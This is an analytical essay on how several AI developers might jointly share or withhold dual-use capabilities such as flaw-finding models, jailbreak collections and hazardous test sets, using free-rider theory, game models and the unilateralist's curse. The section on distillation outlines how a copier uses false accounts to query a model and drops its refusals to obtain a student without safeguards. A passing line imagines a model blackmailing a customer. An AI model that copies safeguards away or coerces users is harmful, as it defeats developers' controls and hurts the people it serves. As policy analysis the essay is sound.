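# Joint sharing of dual-use AI capabilities by several developers, and the free-rider problem

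## What is shared, and why firms hesitate to share it alone

Some AI capabilities can be used both to protect people and to harm them. Developers have to decide whether to publish such a capability, sell it, limit it to a few trusted users or keep it in house, and several developers can make that decision together. The clearest example is finding software flaws. A hospital's security team can use a model to find and fix weaknesses in the hospital's network, but a ransomware gang can use the same model to find them first and break in.

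In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced a model of this kind, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it had no plans to make it generally available. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and found nearly all of them without human steering. One had gone unfixed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security and used in many firewalls. It let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. The counts are Anthropic's own, but the maintainers of OpenBSD and Linux have since repaired these particular flaws, which is decent evidence that they were real.

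Small healthcare operators are among the most likely victims of cyberattacks, along with water, energy and local government, according to *The AI Security Landscape*, Chris Meserole's 2026 testimony to a US House subcommittee. Their defences are weak, and until now they were safe partly because skilled attackers had better uses for their time. Automation removes that protection. Researchers found that even people with little security training could get working exploits from Mythos overnight, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks* in Becker's Hospital Review. Errol Weiss, security chief of Health-ISAC, a nonprofit through which health organisations exchange warnings, told the health-technology outlet DHI that in a long outage "people could die". But hospital staff can use the same ability to find and rank weaknesses, then write and test patches. An ability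 that helps both attackers and defenders is a *dual-use capability*.

Meserole also argued that nobody should have been surprised. In early 2025, a team of researchers predicted that models would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. If the ability lies on a trend line, other developers will reach it soon whatever the first one does. Health-ISAC's May bulletin, *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026), estimated that Chinese firms would catch up in 6 to 12 months. This forecast is rough, but it shows that a single firm's caution can create a *defensive window*, the time during which defenders have a capability and attackers do not.

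### What a developer can share

An *artifact* is anything that developers share other than a finished public product. It may be a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves), a variant of a model with fewer restrictions, a hazardous test set, a collection of jailbreaks, or a list of unpatched flaws. The risk of sharing an artifact depends a good deal on the developer's ability to take it back and to keep outsiders from getting it.

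A developer that releases open weights can do neither. Anyone may download, run and alter them, and the release cannot be undone (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Users can remove the built-in safeguards with a little further training, and some weaken them by accident while training the model for a harmless purpose. Licences don't help much. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military users allegedly used them anyway. Sharing weights privately with another developer is less risky, because outsiders can't get them as long as the recipient's security holds. However, the developer that shared them can't confirm that every copy has been deleted.

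A less restricted variant can stay on the developer's own servers, which makes it the easiest artifact to control. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic began offering qualified security professionals three tiers of access to models with fewer blocking classifiers, the filters that stop dangerous requests. The developer can cut off a user at any time, but the user may keep any exploit the model has already written. Keeping unapproved users out also depends on how well the developer vets applicants and secures its systems. DHI relayed a TechCrunch report that an unauthorised group claimed to have gained access to Mythos, apparently without malicious intent.

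Test sets and jailbreaks are files that nobody can recall once they have been sent, so they stay secret only as long as every holder is careful. A hazardous test set contains questions that reveal whether a model would help somebody make a weapon or mount an attack, so a good one is close to a guide. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards. It stops working on a hosted model when the developer trains against it, but it keeps working on open weights that people have already downloaded.

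A list of unpatched flaws also goes out of date as fixes reach people's machines. Until then it is very valuable to an attacker, and secrecy protects it only partly, because another party with a similar model may find the same flaws independently. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for flaws still awaiting a fix. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. It reveals nothing useful about the flaw, but once the details are public, anyone can check that Anthropic had them on the day it claimed. The number of undisclosed flaws is growing. In an update of 22 May, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, and that verifying, disclosing and patching them was the new bottleneck.

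### Why one firm holds back

A firm that releases something dangerous by itself is the obvious party to blame, and to sue, when somebody misuses it. Anthropic told investors in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, that it could face lawsuits over harm done by its models and might not find adequate insurance. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the October 2026 filing stated that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Companies going public list every risk their lawyers can think of (CBS News quotes a finance professor saying roughly this), so the passage is weak evidence of how much the fear of lawsuits has influenced any actual release decision. The remark about insurers is more specific than usual, however,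 and it gives a firm a reason to act jointly with others, since they might share the blame and the cost.

Firms also hesitate because sharing can help their rivals. Releasing a model's weights gives rivals its capability outright. Access through the developer's servers lets them acquire it more slowly through *adversarial distillation*, in which a rival collects the model's outputs, against the developer's terms, and trains its own model on them. Meserole worries that the rival's model acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. Firms do not object to all copying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. But in dual-use artifacts, safety work is hard to separate from capability. For example, a rival can take a set of hacking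 problems that measures how dangerous a model is and use it to train a model that is better at hacking.

Even a release that goes well mostly benefits other people. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In November OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence*. When this support leads a maintainer to patch Linux, every business that runs Linux is safer, including those that have never paid either company. These sums overstate what the developers give up. A credit probably costs the developer less than its face value, and Anthropic planned to charge participants once the credits ran out, at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Responsible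 conduct also attracts staff. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a practice they admired.

Holding back also costs money. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, quotes a post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had kept Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A firm acting alone can therefore lose whether it shares or waits, but both losses might shrink if its competitors did the same thing at the same time.

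### Four arrangements

Four different arrangements tend to be called cooperation. The table shows who contributes to each one, who benefits, and who could undermine it.

| Arrangement | Who contributes | Who benefits | Who can defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer serves many vetted recipients | The developer | The recipients, and everyone who uses the software they repair | A recipient that leaks or misuses its access; the developer, by withdrawing it |
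| Several developers pool artifacts | Every member, in principle | The members, and indirectly their users | A member that takes without adding, or that leaks |
| Joint open release | Each developer that publishes | Everyone, attackers included | A developer that lets the others publish and keeps its own artifact back |
| Joint withholding | Each developer that gives up sales or a lead | The public, and any competitor that keeps selling | Any member; an outsider can also undo the agreement without ever joining it |

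Project Glasswing, the programme under which Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos, belongs in the top row because everybody used Anthropic's model. It can look like a pool because its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, which all compete with Anthropic in AI. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, whose users include a NATO agency and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. The recipients in such programmes may well share lessons with one another, as Anthropic asked its partners to do where they could, but one company still decides who gets access and when it ends.

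A *pool* needs contributions from several developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that Meserole directs, runs one among its six member companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and its *Progress Update* lists jailbreak repositories among the items they have exchanged. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also all signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter with signatories from banks to carmakers, but the letter is not a pool because signing it does not give anyone else an artifact.

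In a *joint open release*, two or three developers might agree to publish the weights of their flaw-finding models on the same morning, so that no single company takes all the blame if criminals use them. The release would still be irreversible.

*Joint withholding* is the arrangement that people most often think exists when it doesn't. By late November 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused the testing and release of models that fell short of their safety standards, but Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, describes these as each company's own decision. Firms that hold back separately have made no commitment to each other, so either may resume at any time. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the industry does.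 That reading may be a little harsh, since the same prospectus, as Tech Trenches notes, disclosed that Anthropic had recently chosen to delay training a new base model by more than a month. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may soon have a forum for joint decisions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that they are exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing people familiar with the plan, reports that the three hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

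### Public goods, club goods and free riders

A *public good* benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to pay for it. The repaired OpenBSD is a public good because nobody can reserve the safer version for those who funded the search, and one user's safety doesn't reduce another's. A *club good* is also shared, but its owners can exclude non-members. Access to Mythos was a club good. *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes hospital technology chiefs asking for access that their hospitals lacked. In June Anthropic admitted roughly 150 more organisations, including some in healthcare, according to a Becker's story reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). A single programme can produce both kinds of good by reserving the model for members and making the patches available to everyone.

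A *free rider* benefits from a joint effort without doing its share. A developer can free-ride by skimping on its share of the cost, the restraint, or both.

A member of a pool can skimp on contributions by using everyone else's jailbreaks to harden its own model while keeping its own discoveries to itself. The other members lose whatever it would have added, but they still have what they gave each other. Because a pool is a club good, they can also threaten to expel a member if they notice it is withholding.

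A developer can also free-ride by not restraining itself. While the others hold a model back, it sells a similar one to their impatient customers and still enjoys the extra safety that their caution provides. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that Anthropic told investors the rest of the industry might not adopt safety measures like its own, and Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to open. Threatening to expel a firm does little once it has taken the customers. Outsiders also can't easily tell who is holding back. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original start date for the training run that the company says it postponed. One idle member out of six leaves a pool only somewhat poorer, but if five developers keep their weights private and the sixth publishes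 an equally capable model, attackers have the capability, and the five have given up sales only to delay it.

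## Why firms contribute too little to a shared pool

A shared pool can keep working when one member contributes nothing, and every member knows this. Suppose five developers share a collection of jailbreaks. Finding a batch, writing it up and handing it over costs a firm 10 units of money. Each batch is worth 4 to every firm, including the one that supplied it, because all five can train their models to resist it, so the total benefit is 20. If each firm contributes one batch, each receives benefits of 20 and spends 10, for a net gain of 10.

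If one firm stops contributing, it still gets the other four batches, worth 16, and spends nothing, so it ends up with 16 instead of 10. Whatever the others do, a firm that contributes gets back only 4 of the 10 it spends, which leaves it 6 worse off than if it had contributed nothing. All five firms can work this out, so none of them contributes and each ends up with 0.

The economist Mancur Olson made the argument famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, and he thought the problem grew with the size of the group. In the example, this is true if the firms divide a fixed benefit. A batch worth 20 in total gives two firms 10 each, and the contributor breaks even. Among twenty firms, it gives each of them 1, and the contributor loses 9. By this reasoning, it helps that the Frontier Model Forum has only six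 members. It also helps if one member gains enough to contribute alone. If a batch is worth 12 to the largest developer, that developer will contribute whether or not the rest do, and the rest can free-ride.

### Thresholds, best shots and weakest links

Some artifacts are useless until they are complete. Suppose a hazardous test set gives reliable results only once three of the five firms have added their questions. The set is then worth 15 to each of the five, and further contributions add nothing. Contributing still costs a firm 10.

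The outcome is stable only if exactly three firms contribute or none do. With three, each contributor ends up with 5 and each bystander with 15. A contributor that quit would ruin the test set and fall from 5 to 0, while a bystander that joined would fall from 15 to 5. With none, a lone volunteer would lose 10 and get nothing in return. With one or two contributors, each would do better to stop, and with two, a third firm would also gain by joining. With four or five, any contributor could gain 10 by leaving.

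The threshold gives firms a reason to contribute, but they still have to settle which three will. There are ten possible trios, and every firm prefers one that doesn't include it. Contributing is worthwhile only if the chance that exactly two others contribute is above two thirds (two thirds of 15 is 10). If the other four firms decide independently, each with the same probability of contributing, that chance is at most 6 in 16, or 37.5%, which occurs when the probability is one half. Guessing therefore won't work, and the firms have to talk to each other or adopt rules about who owes what.

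Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up, and described two other possibilities. With a *best-shot* good, only the largest contribution counts. A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons is roughly like this, because if five firms each build one and share them, everybody will use the best and the other four are wasted. With a *weakest-link* good, only the smallest contribution counts. The secrecy of a shared hazardous test set is an example, because the set becomes public if one firm leaves it on an open server, even if the other four guard it carefully.

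Both are extreme cases of a threshold. With the benefit still at 15 and the cost at 10, exactly one firm contributes if one contribution is enough. If the benefit depends on all five, either all five contribute or none does. Nobody can free-ride on the other four, because a firm that skimps on security destroys the benefit for itself as well. Hirshleifer found that under-provision is considerably milder for weakest-link goods than for the ordinary kind, and worse for best-shot goods. In the yes-or-no example one firm does build the filter, so the best-shot problem appears only once quality can vary. The builder will not make an improvement that costs 10 and is worth 4 to each firm, although it would be worth 20 to the five together.

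In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested how free-riding varies with the type of public good when people contribute in turn. They report that the results strongly confirmed the theory, with free-riding least common for weakest-link goods and most common for best-shot goods.

In this example, guarding a hazardous test set shared by five firms costs each firm 10, and is worthwhile for a firm only if the probability that the other four all guard it too is above two thirds. If each of the four is 90% likely to guard it, independently of the rest, the probability that all four do is about 66%, which is just too low. A firm that thinks its partners are good but not perfect may therefore reasonably decide not to guard the test set.

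### What repetition changes

Developers interact repeatedly, so a firm that stops contributing today can lose the others' contributions tomorrow. Let δ be the value a firm puts on a payoff in the next round, relative to the same payoff now. It is below 1 because firms are impatient and because the pool may not exist next round. Suppose all five firms contribute until one stops, after which none contributes again.

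A firm that always contributes gets 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). A firm that stops gets 16 once and then nothing. Contributing pays when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 16, which means δ ≥ 0.375.

If the others take an extra round to notice, the defector collects 16 twice, and the second payment is worth 16δ today. The condition becomes

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 16 + 16δ, which means δ² ≥ 0.375, or δ ≥ 0.61 approximately.

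Slow detection makes cooperation harder to sustain because the defector gains for longer and the punishment, arriving later, counts for less. If a defector can collect twelve times before anyone notices, δ has to be at least 0.92 for firms to keep contributing. A firm with a δ of 0.5, perhaps because it gives the pool an even chance of lasting another round, would contribute if the others could spot cheating at once but would cheat if they needed an extra round. Withholding is unusually hard to spot because members can see how many jailbreaks a firm shares but not how many it has found.

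Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result about the speed of AI development rather than the sharing of safety work. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate, and both risk a disaster if either gets too far ahead of safety. Each firm's internal progress stays hidden for a fixed time. If the risk is low enough, the firms can't sustain mutual restraint however short this delay is, and if the risk is high enough, they can sustain it however long the delay is. At intermediate levels of risk, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. Delay does more damage here than in the pool, because a firm that cheats keeps its lead after its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track internal research could shorten the delay.

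Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If every firm expects the others to give nothing in every round, it does best to give nothing too. Cooperation can also fail if firms know when the pool will close. If it is certain to end in December, no firm has a reason to contribute that month. Threatening to stop in December therefore can't deter anyone from giving nothing in November, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

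### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when companies will keep spending on safety even though their competitors might not. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They consider two companies that can each cooperate or defect. A company gets *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. If it thinks that the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

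p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Cooperation is therefore more likely when a firm trusts the other to do its part (high *p*), the shared gain is large (high *a*), the firm loses little if the other defects (*b* is not too low), cheating brings little advantage (low *c*) and everyone does badly if all defect (low *d*).

The jailbreak pool fits this scheme if the other four firms act as a block. In a single round, *a* is 10, *b* is −6, *c* is 16 and *d* is 0. The left side is 16p − 6 and the right side is 16p, so a firm loses 6 by contributing, however much it trusts its partners. Trust begins to matter when the pool repeats. In the table, one condition changes at a time and detection is immediate. Each minimum δ is calculated for a firm that is sure the others will start by contributing.

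| Condition | Change to the example | Result in the repeated pool |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The firm grows surer of the others | With δ at 0.5, it contributes once *p* is above 60% |
| Shared upside | Each firm gets 3 more if all contribute | The minimum δ falls from 0.375 to 0.19 |
| Low exposure | A lone contributor loses 2, not 6 | With δ at 0.5, the minimum *p* falls from 60% to 33% |
| Low advantage | A firm that stops gets 13, not 16 | The minimum δ falls to 0.23 |
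| Shared downside | Each firm loses 4 if nobody contributes | The minimum δ falls to 0.30 |

If the shared loss is larger than 6, a firm would rather contribute alone than see nobody contribute, and the other four can leave the work to that firm. Fear of a disaster may then produce one contributor instead of five. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that in such games, more trust can make a company less willing to cooperate, since it expects another company to do the work.

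They also concede that real cooperation comes in degrees, and that companies may not be able to tell whether a partner is keeping an agreement. This weakens the scheme considerably when it is applied to a pool, because a member can hand over its second-best jailbreaks, on time and in the agreed number, and still appear to be cooperating fully.

### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested the theory with volunteers and real money. Each player receives a sum and may put any part of it into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among all the players, regardless of what each contributed. If there are five players and the fund doubles, a player gets back 40 cents of each dollar they contribute, the same ratio as in the jailbreak pool.

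Across hundreds of public goods experiments, players began by contributing 40 to 50% of their money on average, although a player who cares only about money should contribute nothing. Contributions then fell, and in the final round roughly three quarters of players typically gave nothing. *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* likewise describes contributions falling to nearly zero as players approach a known end. It then examines games without a fixed last round, in which cooperation can last in theory.

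The decline can happen even when most players aren't selfish. According to *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, many people are willing to contribute if others do, but want to give a little less than the others. If everyone gives 90% of the previous round's average, contributions fall by nearly two thirds in ten rounds. Contributions from well-meaning developers could shrink in the same way, while each developer believed it was giving about its fair share.

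The 40 to 50% figure is a poor guide to what developers will do. A company that answers to shareholders is probably less generous than a volunteer with a few dollars at stake, but it also knows who its partners are and can ask them what they have done. Being able to ask may matter a good deal, since *Public Goods*, a survey of the experiments, lists communication and the size of the contributor's own return among the factors that strongly affect cooperation.

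### Recent models of AI firms

Most recent economic models of AI developers are about racing. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes one in which each firm devotes a smaller share of its resources to safety as more firms enter the market. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, helps separate free-riding from rivalry by calculating how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it. With three labs in a race, the delay would have to cut cumulative hazard, a measure of the total risk of catastrophe, by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of this. Another 0.5 comes from each lab ignoring the danger it imposes on the others, which is the free-rider problem itself. The remaining 7.5 comes from the hope of beating the others to a commercial prize.

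These figures describe a scenario, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that it would explain whatever the other two forces couldn't. The split also depends on the order in which he removes the forces. In his main scenario, the contest explains 91% of the extra catastrophe risk from racing if he removes it first, but 39% if he removes the free-rider problem first. Still, the jailbreak pool example leaves out rivalry. Suppose that each contribution also improves the other four firms' models enough to shift sales worth a total of 2 to them from the contributor. If all five contribute, the shifts cancel out and each firm still gets 10. But a firm that stops contributing gets 18 instead of 16, which raises the minimum δ from 0.375 to 0.44.

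There is less research on safety spending itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer and the competing businesses that build products on its model. Both sides can invest in safety, but only the businesses bear the cost of failures. The developer may invest too little because access fees don't fully repay it for the benefit of its investment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety research has large upfront costs and produces ideas that others can use, so firms probably do too little exploratory research. Neither paper models how rival developers decide how much safety work to contribute to a shared pool.

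Gan considers a pool of capability findings, not a safety pool. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, each would bear all the danger its research added, and in the model they would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. However, he assumes that the labs publish and doesn't explain why a lab would give up a finding it could keep, which a theory of contributions has to explain. For now, the claim that AI firms will contribute too little to a safety pool rests mainly on the general theory and the laboratory games.

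### Private reasons to contribute

The Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks voluntarily, which seems to count against the free-rider argument. They may do this because they interact repeatedly, or because contributing brings benefits that go only to the contributor. In the example, a private benefit of more than 6 makes contributing a firm's best choice even in a single round, whatever the others do.

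Askell and colleagues list several such benefits. Customers may pay more for a product they believe is safe, an accident damages the firm's reputation and may get it sued, and employees care about the effects of their work. Amodei's remark about recruits who chose Anthropic for its practices is an example of the last benefit. A firm may also want its own tests to become the industry's standard, since its competitors would have to learn to use tests it already knows. Askell and colleagues add that being first isn't always an advantage, because a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. In those cases, a firm gives up less by taking time to be careful.

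Lower losses are a more complicated reason. If one company's model blackmails a customer, the customer may give up on AI altogether instead of switching to a competitor. Every developer then benefits from its rivals' safety, so sharing a jailbreak with them is worth more to it than the 4 in the example. If that figure rises to 7, a contributor still loses 3 in a single round, but the minimum δ in the repeated pool falls to 0.11, so nearly any firm that expects the pool to continue would contribute. Shared losses can therefore make cooperation much easier, but a company can still enjoy the industry's good reputation while others earn it.

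Reputation and recruitment are also limited as motives for sharing, because customers and job applicants can reward only what they see. A published safety method may impress them, but they won't know about a jailbreak passed confidentially to five competitors. These motives therefore probably encourage firms to publish papers more than to share the most sensitive artifacts, where pooling might help most.

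Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first. Askell and colleagues argue that they still invest in safety because regulation, liability and the market make them pay for more of the harm they cause. AI developers face weaker versions of all three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence on how well these work in the long run. Measuring the shortfall in a shared pool would be even harder, because it requires knowing what each member found and withheld.

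## How one early release can defeat a joint decision

Joint restraint is a weakest-link good, because an attacker needs only one source of a dangerous model. Hirshleifer found that such goods usually suffer less from free-riding than other kinds, but that depends on a firm losing out when it fails to do its part. Suppose that holding a model back costs each of five firms 10 in sales, and that the resulting safety is worth 15 to each of them if all five hold back. A firm that released its model and earned its usual 10 would be 5 worse off. But as the only seller, it would also pick up impatient customers from the other four. If that brought its sales to 20, it would be 5 better off.

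*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, models two firms that improve their AI models for as long as they wait to release them. The first to release takes more than half the market. Both firms would like to wait longer, but neither can count on the other to do so, and they release earlier than a firm with no rival would. Qi finds that a compulsory waiting period leads to less safe releases if firms have to freeze the product when the period begins, because they declare it finished sooner to get ahead of their rival. A delay that developers agree on among themselves could have the same effect.

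### The unilateralist's curse

Joint restraint can fail even if no firm cares about money. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that when several well-meaning people can each take some step alone, the step will be taken too often. They called this the *unilateralist's curse*.

Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model would do more harm than good. Five firms have such a model, and each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging the release as safe. The probability that at least one of them releases it is

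1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 41%.

The figure is 19% with two firms, 65% with ten, and 88% with twenty. This can happen even if no firm is reckless, because the firm that acts is the one that most overestimated the benefits, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Bostrom and colleagues get a similar result when people estimate a value instead of answering yes or no. If the true value of an action is −1 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one of four people acts is about 50%.

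A firm can correct for this without talking to anyone. Its decision changes the outcome only if the other four have all decided against release, since otherwise the capability will be released anyway. So it should ask what it would believe if it knew the other four disagreed. Suppose that safe and harmful releases are equally common and that every firm judges correctly 90% of the time. A firm that thinks a release is safe has a 90% chance of being right, based on its own evidence. If the other four all think it harmful, that chance falls to 1 in 730.

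Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people in this position should demand a larger apparent benefit before acting, and an even larger one as the group grows. They also doubt that real people can do the calculation well. It is harder still for AI developers, who don't know how many competitors have a similar model in house.

### What a vote changes

The firms can also agree to vote and abide by the result. The table uses the same five firms, assuming that they are as likely to mistake a good release for a harmful one as the reverse.

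| Rule | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that a good release does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any firm may release alone | 41% | 0.001% |
| One chosen firm decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of the five must agree | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote gives the wrong result only if at least three of the five firms make the same mistake, so the chance of error falls from 41% to about 0.9%. Requiring unanimity produces the curse in reverse, because a single mistaken veto blocks a good release, and there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five firms will cast one. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

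The best voting rule depends on how much worse it is to release something harmful than to block something good. If good and harmful proposals come up equally often, requiring four votes instead of three is worthwhile only if a harmful release is more than nine times as bad as blocking a good one. Requiring five instead of four is worthwhile only if it is more than 729 times as bad. Firms can reconsider a blocked release next month but can't recall published weights, which is a decent argument for requiring four votes. Unanimity is hard to defend unless the harm would be catastrophic.

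A vote restrains only the firms that take part. Suppose a sixth firm has a similar model, stays out of the agreement and also has a 10% chance of misjudging the danger. The chance of a harmful release then rises from 0.9% to 11%. With three such outsiders, it is 28%. Once there are a few outsiders, recruiting them reduces the risk far more than improving the voting rule does.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that past societies may have been so biased against dissent that the curse happened to offset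 that bias. This reply seems stronger for AI than for whistleblowing, because a developer's investors and customers usually press it to release, whereas Ellsberg's institution pressed him to keep quiet.

### When the firms make the same mistake

These figures hold only if the firms err independently, which is an optimistic assumption. Developers train their models in similar ways and hire each other's staff. If they also pool a hazardous test set, they will all miss any danger the set doesn't cover.

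If the five firms always make the same judgement, the chance of a harmful release is 10% under every rule in the table, because five votes contain no more information than one. If they judge alike half the time and independently the other half, the chance is 25% when any firm may act alone and 5.4% under a majority vote. Correlated judgements therefore make a harmful release less likely when any firm may act alone, but they also remove much of the benefit of voting.

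Whether a shared test set makes a harmful release less likely depends on how the firms decide. Suppose the set cuts each of five firms' error rate from 10% to 4% but makes all five err together. The chance of a harmful release falls from 41% to 4% if any firm may release alone, but rises from 0.9% to 4% if the firms vote by majority. A group that votes should therefore want some members to keep running their own tests.

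### How distillation spreads a capability

The curse is milder for reversible actions. A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers can turn that access off, but adversarial distillation makes the sale much less reversible, because a rival that has collected the model's answers keeps them.

Developers prize methods that automatically generate large amounts of training data, and distillation is one of them, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to a US Senate committee. A developer copying a stronger model, the *teacher*, first needs access to it. It may buy access or, if the teacher's developer doesn't allow that, use false accounts. It then asks the teacher a very large number of questions about the skills it wants, such as programming, and saves the answers. It can discard bad ones, for instance by checking whether the code runs. It then trains its own model, the *student*,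 to give similar answers to the same questions. The student's developer never obtains the teacher's weights, but with enough examples the student also improves on questions nobody asked the teacher.

The student model tends to lack the original's safeguards. Some safeguards are filters that run on the original developer's servers, so the student doesn't learn them. The student could in principle learn the teacher's refusals, but the copier can leave them out of the training data. If the copier then publishes the student's weights, anyone can use the capability, and the original developer can't cut off anyone's access.

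Restricting one model helps little while a comparable one is on general sale. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that access to any one of several similar models could be enough for someone trying to copy their capabilities. If Anthropic reserves its model for vetted defenders and a competitor sells an equally capable one to anyone, the copier will use the competitor's. Anthropic loses the sales, and the public gains almost no time. Developers could delay the copying longer by restricting all such models together, but they would not prevent it, and an agreement to do so might breach antitrust law.

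The time they would gain depends on how much rivals rely on distillation, and the best-known recent case doesn't settle this. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which performed close to the leading American models, and promised to publish its weights. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, he said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He published no evidence with the claim, and *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence.

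The day before Kratsios's post, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, denied the rumours, telling reporters that K3's gains came from original architecture and not from distilling existing models, according to 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, found no public response from Moonshot to Kratsios himself by 23 July. Antena 3's *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială*, relaying a CNN report, says that Moonshot denied the American accusations.

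Some independent evidence supports each side. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. Anthropic had also accused Moonshot in February of using fake accounts to conduct more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. Both make it plausible that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's outputs, but neither shows that it used Fable in particular. Sceptics think Fable came out too recently to have been K3's main source. According to 李, even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3's release, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. If he is right, a joint restriction on American models would slow Chinese developers less than Kratsios's claim suggests, because they could reach most of that performance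 by themselves.

### How long a lead lasts

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI finds the closed model that an open one matches and counts the months between their releases, as described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

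The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws and breaking cryptography. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The 7-month figure comes from longer exercises in simulated networks. In one of these, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the longer exercises weaker evidence because there are few of them and the simulated networks have no defenders. It also warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the sudden improvement it saw in Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

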